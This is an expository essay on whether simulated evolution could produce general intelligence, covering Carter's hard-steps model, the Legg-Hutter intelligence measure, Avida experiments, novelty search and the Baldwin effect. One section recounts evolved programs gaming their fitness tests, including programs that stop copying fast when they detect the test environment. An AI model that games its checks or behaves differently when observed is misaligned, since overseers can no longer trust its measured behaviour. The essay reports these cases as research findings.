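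One of three gaps in the evidence is that all these animals inherited traits from the same ancestor. Nervous systems of this kind may have evolved only once, and the ancestor may also have had some obscure feature that made later intelligence possible. Shulman and Bostrom compare this to eyes. The eyes of humans, octopuses and fruit flies differ greatly in anatomy, but all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the animals' common ancestor already had. If the ancestral nervous system had a similarly lucky design, every intelligent animal on Earth benefits from the same luck.

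A clever animal may also have the wrong kind of mind to build on. A chess program beats people at chess, but nobody can extend its methods to everything else people do. Octopus or crow brains might have a similar limit, in which case we can learn little from their evolution about how hard it is to reach human intelligence.

Finally, no other living species has reached the human level. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suggest that language could have made the last stretch hard. Some linguists think human language depends on a single operation that combines two items into a set and can be repeated to build complex expressions. If that ability required a particular combination of genetic variants, none useful alone, natural selection could not have assembled it gradually. With N variants that each have two forms, only one combination in 2^N would be right. Other researchers think language evolved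 step by step under selection, as the eye did. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) also treats symbolic language as a bottleneck, alongside the genetic code.

The lack of a second humanlike species is weaker evidence than it seems that humanlike intelligence is hard to evolve, because the first species to develop technology tends to take over the niche and may prevent another from appearing. Neanderthals, whose intelligence may have been close to ours, died out after modern humans spread, although researchers dispute whether we were the cause.

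### Carter's hard steps

The timing of evolution provides separate evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligence took about as long to appear on Earth as the Sun will last. Biology has little to do with the physics of stars, so there is no obvious reason for the two times to be similar. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars burn out, we should probably find ourselves on a much younger planet. If it usually took much longer, most planets would never produce it, and the few that did would mostly produce it late. Carter concluded that intelligence is very unlikely to evolve in the time available.

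He explained the difficulty by supposing that evolution had to pass through one or more *hard steps*. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, defines these as necessary events that would happen given unlimited time but are improbable in the time available. He compares them to throwing two sixes in a row with a die, which is likely in hundreds of throws but unlikely in a dozen.

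Suppose that a planet stays habitable for a time T and that intelligence requires n hard steps in order. The chance of completing them all by time t is proportional to t^n. Among the rare planets that succeed, the average finishing time is therefore

T × n / (n + 1)

and the steps fall, on average, at equal intervals, with one more such interval left at the end. This gives a simple rule: the number of hard steps is roughly the time already used divided by the time remaining. Carter at first thought that the Earth had used about five billion years and had about five billion left, which suggested one or two steps. Later work on the climate cut the remaining time to about one billion years, and he raised his estimate to five or six.

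Shulman and Bostrom use an example from the economist Robin Hanson to explain why the steps should be evenly spaced even if some are far harder than others. Someone has one hour to pick five locks, one after another, by trial and error. On average the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. We hear only about people who succeed. In a typical success the times might be 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The two easy locks take much less time than the others, but the three harder ones take similar times, because nobody who spent ten hours on a lock finished within the hour.

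About one person in 10,000 wins this game by opening all five locks. If the hardest lock took a million years on average instead of 100 hours, only about one person in a trillion would win, but the winners' times would look almost the same. Similarly, we can infer little from the timing of events on Earth about how hard the hardest steps were.

Timing is much better evidence for a limit on the number of hard steps. Intelligence appeared 4.4 billion years into a habitable period of 5.5 billion years, or 80% of the way through. If there were seven hard steps, only 0.8^7, or 21%, of the planets that evolve intelligence before becoming uninhabitable would do so this early. With twenty steps the figure falls to about 1%, and with a hundred to about two in ten billion. Hundreds of hard steps are therefore very improbable, unless the Earth was going to become uninhabitable much sooner than climate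 models suggest.

The estimated number of hard steps may need to come down again. Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, modelled how plants, rock weathering and climate will interact as the Sun brightens. They found that land plants could survive for another 1.6 to 1.86 billion years, which would lower the best estimate to between two and three. Fewer hard steps would not necessarily make the evolution of intelligence more likely, since a single step could be arbitrarily improbable.

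Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to estimate how improbable the steps to intelligence were. They began by treating every order of magnitude for each step's average duration as equally likely, up to a ceiling of 10^19 years, and then updated on the dates in the fossil record. The dates ruled out very fast steps but not very slow ones. Using a model with three steps, they assigned over 99% probability to intelligence having less than a 1% chance of evolving in the Earth's lifetime.

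That figure depends heavily on the ceiling. They had to lower it to 40 billion years, which they considered unrealistic, to give even a 10% probability to rates at which intelligence has better than a 10% chance of evolving. But the fossil record fits a step that takes a trillion years about as well as one that takes 10^19 years, so the weight given to each depends on prior opinion. The study is strong evidence that timing cannot rule out extreme luck, but much weaker evidence that such luck occurred.

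### A model without hard steps

Carter's argument assumed that nothing else delayed us. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, argue that we evolved late because the Earth took a long time to become suitable for us. Humans need an atmosphere with more than half of today's oxygen, which the Earth has had reliably for only about the last 400 million years, or 9% of its history. Animals and complex cells also needed oxygen, though much less. On this view, each step happened fairly soon after the environment allowed it.

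A step is usually called hard because it appears to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues offer other explanations for this. Other lineages may have taken the same step and died out without leaving recognisable fossils. The first lineage to take it may also have filled the available niche, or changed the planet so that no other lineage could follow. Photosynthesis, for example, added oxygen to the air and so destroyed the conditions in which life began. They also question whether human intelligence is a single step, since tool use, problem-solving and social learning all exist in other species. They claim to have provided a testable alternative to Carter's model, but not to have falsified it.

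In his reply, *Life Without Hard Steps?*, which he updated when the paper was published, Hanson grants that any particular step might have been delayed until the environment allowed it. But he objects that the major changes in the history of life are roughly evenly spaced, with gaps about as long as the time the Earth has left. Hard steps predict both facts, which would otherwise be a remarkable coincidence. He also thinks the absence of visible aliens requires some very improbable step, and that Mills and colleagues do not say where it would be.

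The spacing is weaker evidence than it seems, because the hard-steps model predicts equal gaps only on average, with large variation, and researchers choose candidate events partly by whether they are well spaced. The absence of aliens could also be due to obstacles that arise after intelligence evolves, such as the difficulty of travelling between stars, and these would have no bearing on L.

Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, combines the two views by keeping the hard steps but subtracting about 1.5 billion years during which the planet was still changing and the next step could not occur. This lowers his best estimate of the number of hard steps from four to between two and three. He suggests that these were photosynthesis that releases oxygen, the origin of complex cells, and the arrival of humans. He includes humans because he sees no fundamental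 reason why a technological species could not have appeared at any time in the past 500 million years.

Astronomers may be able to test these ideas by looking for oxygen-rich atmospheres on other planets. If such atmospheres are common, and living things produce them, the early steps were probably not hard. But we would learn little about how hard the step from animals to humans was.

### How large L could be

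A simulation that starts with nervous systems does not have to repeat the origin of life, photosynthesis or complex cells, so any luck those steps took adds nothing to L. It also does not have to wait for oxygen. If Mills and colleagues are right and no later step was hard, L could be close to 1.

Even if Carter's model is right, few hard steps are likely to fall within the period the simulation covers. If there were four hard steps and the last was the arrival of humans, the other three could have fallen anywhere in the preceding 4.4 billion years. The chance that none of those three fell in the last 600 million years is (3.8/4.4)^3, or about 64%, and the chance that two or more did is about 5%. By similar reasoning, Shulman and Bostrom infer with high confidence that at most one hard step has occurred since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, about six million years ago.

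These figures are based on the assumption that a step, once taken, is permanent. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022) found in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* that if catastrophes can undo steps, hard steps may cluster on successful planets, especially near the end. Some of the rise in complexity over the past 500 million years could then reflect unrecognised hard steps. Shulman and Bostrom considered a similar objection and thought that, at plausible rates of catastrophe, the extra chances that come with more time would largely offset the effect.

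Evolution therefore probably didn't depend on a long chain of lucky events after the first nervous systems, or on extreme luck in getting from a worm's behaviour to a crow's. But one step between clever animals and humans may still have been very hard. If such a step takes 600 billion years on average, a run equivalent to 600 million years has about one chance in a thousand of including it, and L is about 1,000. If it takes 600 trillion years, L is about a million. The fossil record would look much the same in either case.

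Our ancestors may also have been lucky in the kind of nervous system they evolved, and starting the simulation after that step avoids the need for similar luck only if the designer starts with an equally good nervous system. Shulman and Bostrom describe how the timing of evolution could fail to reveal this luck. Nervous systems might evolve quickly on most planets, but whichever kind came first would occupy all the niches, and perhaps only one kind in a million could evolve into a human brain. A designer who invented a simple nervous system would then probably choose a kind that couldn't. Copying a living animal's nervous system would be safer, because that animal inherited whatever made ours possible, but the copy would have to include the feature that mattered, which nobody has identified.

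If several lucky events are needed, a designer, unlike nature, can save the population after each one and repeat only the next stage. Suppose a run has three stages, each with one chance in a thousand of success. Starting again from the beginning after every failure would take a billion attempts on average, while saving after each success would take about 3,000 attempts at single stages. This works only if the designer can tell that a stage has succeeded, which would be difficult if the crucial change were a brain design whose benefits appeared much later.

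The biological evidence thus makes a small L plausible but sets no upper limit. Only SIA, for those who accept it, rules out astronomical values. Even a moderate L of 1,000 would make a simulation much harder to complete. With Cotra's 10^41 FLOP per run, finishing in ten years on today's largest data centre would require cutting the computation by 14.5 orders of magnitude instead of 11.5.

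## Selecting only for general intelligence, and avoiding dead ends

The main reason to expect a large S, the factor by which a designer can cut the computation, is that the designer could select only for general intelligence.

### Inefficiencies in natural selection

Shulman and Bostrom list several ways in which natural selection is a poor method of producing intelligence:

- Much of the selection acts on traits unrelated to intelligence. Immune systems and parasites, for example, keep evolving to overcome each other.
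- Intelligence has costs, such as the energy a brain uses, and these can outweigh the benefit of smarter behaviour.
- Dangerous environments make intelligence less valuable, because an animal that will probably die young has little time to use what it learns. Improvements then spread slowly, which delays any later improvement that builds on them.
- Mutations that always kill keep recurring. Natural selection also can't use the fact that some mutations have similar effects to predict which others will do harm.
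- A population can get stuck at a local optimum, a design that no small change improves although better designs exist elsewhere.

They think someone using evolutionary algorithms could avoid these problems fairly easily. But they found no basis for estimating the saving, which for all they knew "could be 5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude".

If Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP were reduced by 5 orders of magnitude, today's largest data centre would still need 30 million years to run the search. A reduction of 10 orders would bring that down to about 300 years. A reduction of 25 orders would leave only 10^16 FLOP, which a single human brain performs in ten seconds on Cotra's figures, so the whole search could hardly test one humanlike candidate.

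The need to test candidates therefore limits S. Raising one humanlike candidate to the age of thirty would take about 10^24 FLOP, so raising a million would take about 10^30. A search that did this could save at most 11 orders of magnitude, slightly less than the 11.5 needed to finish in ten years. Saving more would require fewer candidates, simpler brains or shorter tests.

Removing some of evolution's inefficiencies would probably speed up the search less than it seems. Suppose an animal's success depends equally on n independent traits, one of which is intelligence. Selection on overall success then improves each trait only 1/√n times as fast as equally strong selection on that trait alone. If n is 10,000, selecting only for intelligence would improve it a hundred times as fast, a speedup of two orders of magnitude. For a speedup of five orders, n would have to be ten billion. The speedup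 would be larger wherever natural selection worked against intelligence, because evolution was making no progress toward it there.

Avoiding lethal mutations may save even less, because many of them kill an embryo before it has much of a brain, and N includes only the computation that brains perform.

A very large saving would therefore have to come mainly from setting tests that intelligence always helps to pass and from avoiding local optima, both of which depend on the fitness function.

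### A formula for general intelligence

Shulman and Bostrom mention a suggestion by Shane Legg that fitness could depend on a smooth series of pure intelligence tests. Such tests need a definition of intelligence that applies to any kind of candidate. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, offer one. They define intelligence as an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn this into a formula:

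Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Υ(π) is the universal intelligence of an agent π. The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. In each environment, the agent receives observations and rewards and responds with actions. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ.

K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print it in a loop. A long random string has high complexity, because usually no program much shorter than the string can print it.

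There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have equal weight. The formula halves the weight for every extra bit of complexity. Legg and Hutter justify this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Most people who see the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 to come next. The polynomial 2k^4 − 20k^3 + 70k^2 − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but then gives 58. Someone who answers 10 is using Occam's razor, and Legg and Hutter want their measure to reward agents that do the same.

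The weighting favours generalists. Suppose one agent earns the maximum reward in a single 30-bit environment and nothing elsewhere. It scores 2^−30, or about one in a billion. Another agent earns half the maximum in three simple environments of 5, 6 and 7 bits. It scores 0.5 × (1/32 + 1/64 + 1/128), or about 0.027, almost 30 million times higher. For the same reason, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, would have very low universal intelligence.

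### Turning the formula into a test

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. To be sure of finding the shortest program, one would have to know what every shorter program does, and there is no general way to tell whether a running program will ever stop. Legg and Hutter suggest replacing K with a measure that also counts running time, such as the computable one devised by the computer scientist Leonid Levin.

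José Hernández-Orallo and a colleague had already used Levin's measure to build the C-Test, a set of letter puzzles with known complexities. One of the easier puzzles is a, d, g, j, where the next letter is m. The results were intuitively reasonable when people took the test. But it only involves spotting patterns, and Legg and Hutter wanted a test that required agents to act. Legg and Veness (2011) warned in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that turning the formula into a practical test was not straightforward, but they built a prototype and used it to compare several artificial agents.

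The score also depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer whose programs K measures. Switching to another machine changes the complexity of any environment by at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small for reasonable machines. But each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a difference of 10 bits changes the weight about a thousandfold, and 100 bits changes it by a factor of about 10^30. These differences matter most for simple environments, which would make up most of a practical test. The designer's choice of programming language therefore partly determines which abilities the test rewards.

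*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to decision-making in many environments but rejects the use of Occam's razor to give simpler environments more weight. Without Occam's razor, the designer would need some other reason to weight one environment more than another.

Using the formula directly as a fitness function would also make progress on complex environments hard to detect. Once every candidate can handle the simple environments, a candidate that masters an environment with a complexity of 40 bits gains at most 2^−40, about one part in a trillion. Small random differences in the scores on easy environments would hide that gain. And complex environments aren't always difficult. Legg and Hutter describe a very complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so it can't separate able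 candidates from useless ones.

Graded tests could solve both problems. The designer would start with trivial tasks and give more weight to harder ones as the population improved. Some easy tasks would remain so that candidates did not become narrow. Selection would then always act on tasks that some candidates can do and others can't.

### Candidates that pass without the intended ability

A high score is evidence of intelligence only if there is no easier way to get one. Legg and Hutter make this point about IQ tests. A person who does well on them is unlikely to be relying on separate tricks for completing number sequences and matching shapes, but a computer program could do so, and it might get a respectable IQ score while being nearly useless at anything else.

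Selection makes the problem worse because it favours anything that raises the score. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects anecdotes of this from researchers who work with evolving programs. In one, Karl Sims was evolving simulated creatures to move quickly over the ground. He hoped for legs or a snakelike wriggle, but some of the creatures evolved tall, rigid bodies and gained their speed by falling over.

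In another case, an evolutionary algorithm had to repair a faulty program for sorting lists. The fitness function checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. The algorithm produced a program that always returned an empty list, which contains no numbers out of order.

In the most worrying case, Charles Ofria, a computer scientist who studies self-copying programs, tried to prevent mutations from making the programs copy themselves faster. His system measured each mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds rose anyway, because the programs had evolved not to copy themselves when given the test's inputs, so they passed the test and then copied quickly elsewhere. Ofria changed the test inputs to resemble the normal ones. Programs then evolved that randomly either performed or skipped the tasks that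 raised their speed, and some of them still passed the test.

In each case the researchers could see that something had gone wrong, because they knew what walking, sorting or slow copying looked like. General intelligence is much harder to recognise by inspection. Mistakes would also take longer to correct. If an experiment takes an afternoon, a researcher can fix the fitness function and try again, but if a run takes ten years, every serious loophole may add another decade.

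A designer could make cheating harder by using many varied environments and replacing them often. Legg and Hutter argue that if an agent does well in an enormous range of environments, it doesn't matter whether it uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table of stored answers. Their argument works for their full formula, which covers every computable environment, but a practical test covers only a sample, and candidates may evolve to exploit whatever the sampled environments have in common.

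### Rewarding only the final goal

Even a test with no loopholes may be too hard for evolution to pass. The best-known demonstration of this used Avida, software in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for running time. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues rewarded these programs for performing logic functions and reported the results in 2003 in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*.

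Each population had room for 3,600 programs and began with copies of a single ancestor, which had 50 instructions and could only copy itself. A program ran faster if it performed any of nine logic functions on strings of 32 binary digits. The most complex function, EQU, compares two strings and gives a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they differ. Performing one of the easiest functions doubled a program's speed, and performing EQU multiplied it by 32.

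EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when the researchers rewarded all nine functions, but in none of 50 when they rewarded only EQU, even though the EQU-only populations produced more designs (an average of 21.5 million, compared with 12.2 million).

In the formula for the time to success, L was about 2 with the simpler rewards and probably at least 17 without them. None of the 50 populations without those rewards evolved EQU, which would have been unlikely if more than about 6% of such populations could.

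EQU requires many instructions working together. The shortest program the researchers could write for it has 19 instructions, and the ancestor would have needed at least 16 mutations to become that program. If only EQU is rewarded, selection does not favor the first 15. The simpler functions acted as stepping stones, intermediate designs from which later ones can evolve. Rewarding them preserved groups of instructions that could then be used to perform EQU. In the population the researchers studied most closely, the first program to perform EQU depended on 35 instructions, 22 of which were also needed for simpler functions.

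Lenski and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they "stacked the deck" by choosing a function that could evolve from simpler useful ones. They reply that evolutionary theory requires this. That is a good answer for biologists, who want to know whether complex features can evolve. For a designer, it means somebody has to reward the simpler functions. The researchers could do so because they could list every logic function with one or two inputs, but nobody has a comparable list of the abilities that lead to general intelligence.

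The list of rewarded functions may not have to be complete, however. The researchers also tried 36 environments in which they withheld the reward for one or two of the simpler functions. EQU evolved at least once in every environment, and in 124 of the 360 populations overall (34%, compared with 46% when they rewarded every function). There were many routes to EQU, and no single stepping stone was essential.

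### When rewarding progress leads the wrong way

Rewarding only EQU failed because selection had nothing to act on until a program performed it. One remedy is to reward candidates for getting closer to the goal, but this can lead them into a dead end. Researchers call a fitness function *deceptive* when it does this. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens around your fingers when you pull them apart. To escape, you first have to push your fingers together, but a fitness function that measured the distance between them would reward pulling them apart.

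Lehman and Stanley tested the idea with simulated robots in a maze. A small neural network controlled each robot, using sensors for the distance to nearby walls and the direction of the goal. In one version of the experiment, robots scored more the closer they finished to the goal. In another, Lehman and Stanley ignored the goal and scored each robot by how unusual its finishing position was:

novelty = average distance from the robot's finishing position to the k nearest finishing positions of other robots

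The comparison included current robots and an archive of earlier ones that were unusual when they appeared. Lehman and Stanley call this method *novelty search*. As a control, they gave some populations random scores. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that reached the goal.

| Maze | Selecting for closeness to the goal | Selecting for novelty | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
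| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not reported |

(For the hard maze, a later passage in the paper gives 4 successes out of 40 for closeness to the goal.)

The hard maze has dead ends that come close to the goal. A robot that enters one scores well, and its descendants can improve only by first moving away and scoring worse. Selecting for closeness to the goal was therefore no better than selecting at random. Novelty search avoided this problem because once several robots had finished in a dead end, finishing there was no longer new.

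In the medium maze, novelty search took an average of 18,274 evaluations to find a solution, while selecting for closeness took 56,334. In the hard maze, each run could use up to 250,000 evaluations. Counting failed runs, selecting for closeness used more than 3 million evaluations per success, more than 70 times as many as novelty search, which used about 42,000.

Novelty search also did better at evolving a two-legged robot that could walk. Over 50 runs, the best robots travelled an average of 4.04 metres in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 metres when Lehman and Stanley selected for distance. A robot that rocks back and forth has begun to learn to walk, but it may fall over sooner than one that lunges, so selecting for distance can eliminate it.

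These results don't show that a designer should ignore intelligence and select for novelty. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls of the hard maze, robots could always finish somewhere new by wandering into the empty space outside, and novelty search nearly always failed. A mind can behave in far more ways than a robot in a walled maze, and most new behaviours would not be intelligent. The designer also has to decide what counts as different behaviour. Finishing position was a sensible choice for a maze, but general intelligence has no obvious equivalent. Lehman and Stanley suggest combining the two methods, for example by rewarding both novelty and progress.

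The experiments weaken the assumption that biological evolution was slow because it had no goal. Some traits that seem unrelated to intelligence may have been stepping stones towards it. Feathers, for example, probably kept dinosaurs warm before any of their descendants flew, and a designer who selected only for flight might have bred feathers out. Similarly, selecting only for intelligence may remove traits that would have made higher intelligence possible.

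### Whether a graded curriculum would be enough

Shulman and Bostrom would reply that the designer can supply the intermediate steps through graded tests, or give a stuck population more freedom to explore. Graded tests have worked in practice, and Avida in effect used them by rewarding simpler functions.

Lehman and Stanley accept that such methods can work but object that they require detailed knowledge of the problem. To write a good curriculum, the designer has to know which abilities come before others. They argue that for an ambitious goal, it may be impossible to identify the right stepping stones in advance. The Avida results partly weaken this objection, because populations often evolved EQU with one or two stepping stones missing. But they still had at least six simpler functions to build on, all closely related to EQU.

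Ordering tests by complexity, as the Legg-Hutter measure suggests, would avoid having to choose each intermediate test by hand. But it would help only if candidates that solve simple tests are also well placed to evolve solutions to harder ones. This was not true in the hard maze, where a robot deep in a dead end scored well but was badly placed to improve.

A strict curriculum could block progress. In the Avida population that Lenski and colleagues studied most closely, the mutation just before EQU appeared destroyed a simpler function and cut fitness by more than half. Only two programs had that design. The next mutation produced EQU, and when the researchers reversed the earlier, harmful mutation, EQU disappeared. In 20 of the 23 successful populations, the mutation that produced EQU also destroyed at least one simpler function. If a designer had deleted every candidate that failed a test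 its parent could pass, none of those 20 steps could have happened, though the populations might have found other routes. A good curriculum therefore has to keep some candidates that perform worse than their parents, which reduces the computation it saves.

The designer might be able to automate the curriculum. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) proposes algorithms that generate their own learning environments as part of a larger system for producing general AI. Clune considered generating the environments the hardest and least understood part of the plan. Candidates could also compete with each other, so that the tests get harder as the opponents improve. Lehman and Stanley note that this method has had some impressive successes, but that such contests often settle into mediocrity, cycle through the same strategies, or end when one side gets so far ahead that the other can no longer learn from it.

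The evidence therefore supports the claim that good fitness functions produce savings, but it doesn't support any particular value of S. The gain of nearly two orders of magnitude was in the hard maze, which novelty search could solve in tens of thousands of evaluations. Nobody knows whether the gain would grow or shrink for a problem as large as general intelligence.

### What perfect hindsight would save

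A designer who knew how human evolution turned out could skip every branch that did not lead to us. Imagine starting with the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees, about six million years ago, and simulating only the hominins, the branch that led to humans. Assume that an average of 10^5 of them were alive at any time and that each brain performed 10^15 FLOP/s, Cotra's figure for a modern human. Six million years is about 2 × 10^14 seconds, so

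10^5 hominins × 10^15 FLOP/s × 2 × 10^14 seconds = 2 × 10^34 FLOP

This estimate is rough, because the population is a guess and early hominins had brains about a third the size of ours. But it is about five million times (6.7 orders of magnitude) smaller than Cotra's 10^41. Today's largest data centre would still need about 600,000 years. To finish in ten years, the designer would have to reduce the computation by another 4.8 orders of magnitude in some other way.

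Hindsight could reduce the computation further. If the designer simulated only one direct ancestor at a time, the total would fall to 2 × 10^29 FLOP, which the data centre could perform in about six years. But selection can't act on a population of one. The designer would have to supply each useful mutation at the right moment, and anyone who knew all of them would already know how to build a human brain.

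Real designers would lack this hindsight, and they would gain from dropping lineages only if they chose better than chance. Suppose that one lineage in ten will lead to general intelligence, and the designer keeps one of the ten at random. Each run then takes a tenth of the computation but has a tenth of the chance of success, so S and L both rise tenfold and cancel out.

It is hard to see how a designer could have identified our own lineage as the one to favor. During the age of the dinosaurs, our ancestors were small mammals that showed no obvious sign of leading to general intelligence. Even after the split from chimpanzees, hominins walked upright for millions of years before their brains became much larger than those of other apes, so an intelligence test might have given little reason to prefer them. Upright walking may have mattered because it freed the hands for making tools, but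 a designer selecting only for intelligence would have had no reason to reward it.

The calculation also assumes that the designer already has the equivalent of an ape's brain. Nobody knows how to build one, and evolution took about 99% of the time since the first nervous systems to produce it. If the designer knew which lineage to follow, evolving it might not take much more computation. If the ancestral population averaged a million animals, each with a brain performing 10^12 FLOP/s, the preceding 594 million years would add only another 2 × 10^34 FLOP. But the designer would have to pick the right lineage over 600 million years instead of six million, starting from the wormlike ancestor that we share with octopuses.

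## Leaving out maturation and the body

Natural selection can act on a human brain only after years of growth and learning, and the brain needs a body to keep it alive. A simulated candidate might skip much of this. How much computation that would save depends on which parts of childhood, and of having a body, contribute to intelligence.

### Childhood on a faster clock

If a computer ran a simulated brain a million times faster than a real one, a twenty-year childhood would take about ten minutes. This would reduce the calendar time simulated evolution takes, because generations have to follow one another. Fitting the six million years since our split from chimpanzees into a decade would require lives to pass 600,000 times as fast as they did in nature.

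However, the computation stays the same. A data centre performing 10^21 FLOP/s could run one humanlike brain at a million times natural speed or a million brains at natural speed. Either way, it would simulate about ten million years of brain activity in a decade, enough for about 300,000 thirty-year lives.

To save computation, the designer has to simulate less of each life. Childhood combines growth and learning. The simulation can skip the growth of bones and muscles, and a program can start with a full-sized network. Learning is harder to leave out, because the ability to learn is part of general intelligence, and the obvious way to measure it is to let the candidate learn something. Shulman and Bostrom still think it plausible that a good test could use far fewer operations than simulating a brain for a natural lifetime.

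If one day of testing could replace thirty years, the computation per humanlike candidate would fall about 11,000-fold. The reduction would be much smaller for most of the animals in Cotra's estimate. A nematode lives for about three weeks, so simulating only one day of its life would reduce the computation only about 20-fold.

Short tests also favour early developers. A foal can stand within hours of birth, while a newborn baby can't hold up its head, so a designer who tested both on their first day would keep the foal.

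Testing at several ages might avoid this mistake. In *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development*, Fehrman, Morra and Naumann (2026) evolved small programs that wire a simulated animal's neural network as it grows. The animals had to follow moving stripes or approach a light. When the researchers selected for performance only at the youngest stage, or only at maturity, the networks generally failed at other ages. Selecting for average performance at three ages produced networks that often worked throughout development, including at ages not used for selection.

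But these networks grew without learning, so the program could produce the network for any age directly. What a child knows at ten depends on what happened at nine, so a designer can't test a ten-year-old learner without first simulating the earlier years or finding some substitute for them.

### How learning can speed up evolution

Learning takes computation, but it can reduce the number of generations evolution needs. In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed that learning could guide evolution even though offspring don't inherit what their parents learned. Biologists call this the *Baldwin effect*.

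Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, demonstrated it with a deliberately extreme model. Each organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections, and one gene controls each connection. Each gene takes one of three forms:

- 1 sets the connection correctly.
- 0 sets it incorrectly.
- ? leaves the setting to learning.

The network helps the organism only if all 20 connections are correct. Without the ? form, there would be 2^20 (about a million) possible sets of genes, and having 19 correct genes would be no better than having none. Avida's programs faced the same difficulty when the researchers rewarded only EQU.

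Learning changes this. During its life, an organism makes up to 1,000 trials. On each trial it sets its ? connections at random, and it stops if the network works. Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, give the fitness of an organism that succeeds on trial g as

fitness = 1 + 19 × (1 − g / 1000)

An organism born with all 20 connections correct scores 20, and one that never succeeds scores 1.

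An organism with ten 1s and ten ?s can set its ten ? connections in 1,024 ways, so it has about a 62% chance of finding the right one in 1,000 trials. If it succeeds on trial 400, its fitness is 12.4. An organism with fifteen 1s and five ?s needs only 32 trials on average, which would give it a fitness of about 19.4. An organism with even one 0 can never succeed. Organisms without 0s can now be rewarded for being nearly right, so the population can improve in steps.

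Hinton and Nowlan started with 1,000 organisms whose genes were half ?s, a quarter 1s and a quarter 0s. On average, only about three of these organisms have no 0s. Yet the 0s disappear within about 20 generations, leaving roughly 55% 1s and 45% ?s, according to *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024). Twenty generations contain 20,000 organisms, whereas a blind search would need about a million.

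Learning in this model reduces the number of organisms needed, but it probably doesn't save computation. Hinton and Nowlan argued that a trial is much faster, and takes much less energy, than producing a whole organism. That is true in nature, but a computer can copy an organism almost instantly, so the trials take most of the time. The first generation alone can use a million trials (1,000 organisms with 1,000 trials each), about as many as random guessing would need to find the right network.

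The comparison is a little unfair, because Hinton and Nowlan used random guessing only to keep the model simple. A learning method that gets feedback on partial progress would need far fewer trials. *The Effects of Learning in Morphologically Evolving Robot Systems* reports a more realistic case, in which robots that learned as "infants" needed 8 generations to reach speeds that took 21 with evolution alone. The learning robots used many more evaluations, but they also did much better when both groups had the same number.

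Hinton and Nowlan acknowledged that the Baldwin effect matters only where evolution would otherwise be difficult. If small genetic improvements already lead smoothly to the goal, learning isn't needed to reach it.

### Whether evolution would shorten childhood by itself

Fontanari and Santos point out that the original simulation showed only that the ability to learn spreads. Many ?s remained, so it didn't show learned abilities gradually becoming innate, and it isn't evidence that a designer's later candidates would need less training.

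They therefore ran the model until every organism was genetically identical. The fully correct set of genes took over in about 17% of runs with learning, compared with an estimated 9 in 100 million without it. When it did, this took about 2,000 generations on average, a hundred times as long as removing the 0s. It took so long partly because an organism with two or three ?s soon guesses them and does almost as well as one born with the right network, so there is little selection against the last few ?s. The correct genes were most likely to take over when organisms had about 250 trials per life, not 1,000.

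Houghton found the same pattern when organisms cooperated instead of learning. A group of four succeeded if, for each of the 20 genes, at least one member had the correct form. The average number of correct genes per organism rose quickly to 16 and then slowed, because groups whose members each had 16 correct genes already succeeded 97% of the time.

Learning can even make innate ability worse. In *Relocating Nonlinearity*, Le (2026) evolved computer programs whose output went to a separate learning algorithm, which started from scratch with each program. In 44 of the 63 combinations of problem and learner, the programs came to depend more on the learner over time. They became able to do without it in only four, three of which were ordinary genetic programming with no separate learner. On one problem, the best program's accuracy without the learner fell from 71% to 39%, while its accuracy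 with the learner rose to 100%.

This dependence does no harm if every agent keeps its learning algorithm. But it means a designer can't count on childhoods getting shorter as the run goes on. Penalising slow learning would again favour candidates that develop early over those that end up most capable.

### Inheriting what the parents learned

A computer can copy a parent's learned connections into its offspring, which biology mostly can't do. Researchers call this *Lamarckian* evolution, after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who believed that organisms inherit traits their parents acquired. If each candidate then needed only 1% of the full training, the computation per candidate would fall a hundredfold. *Enhancing robot evolution through Lamarckian principles* describes a Lamarckian system that writes a robot's learned controller back into its genome.

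Copying a trained network into the genome is simple only if the genome lists the connections directly. If the genome contains rules for growing a network, the designer has to find new rules that would grow the trained network, which Hinton and Nowlan considered very hard to compute.

The offspring also have to resemble their parents. *Evolving Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes that when a simulated robot's body mutates, its sensors and motors change position, so an inherited controller may no longer fit, in which case the robot needs retraining that takes a lot of compute.

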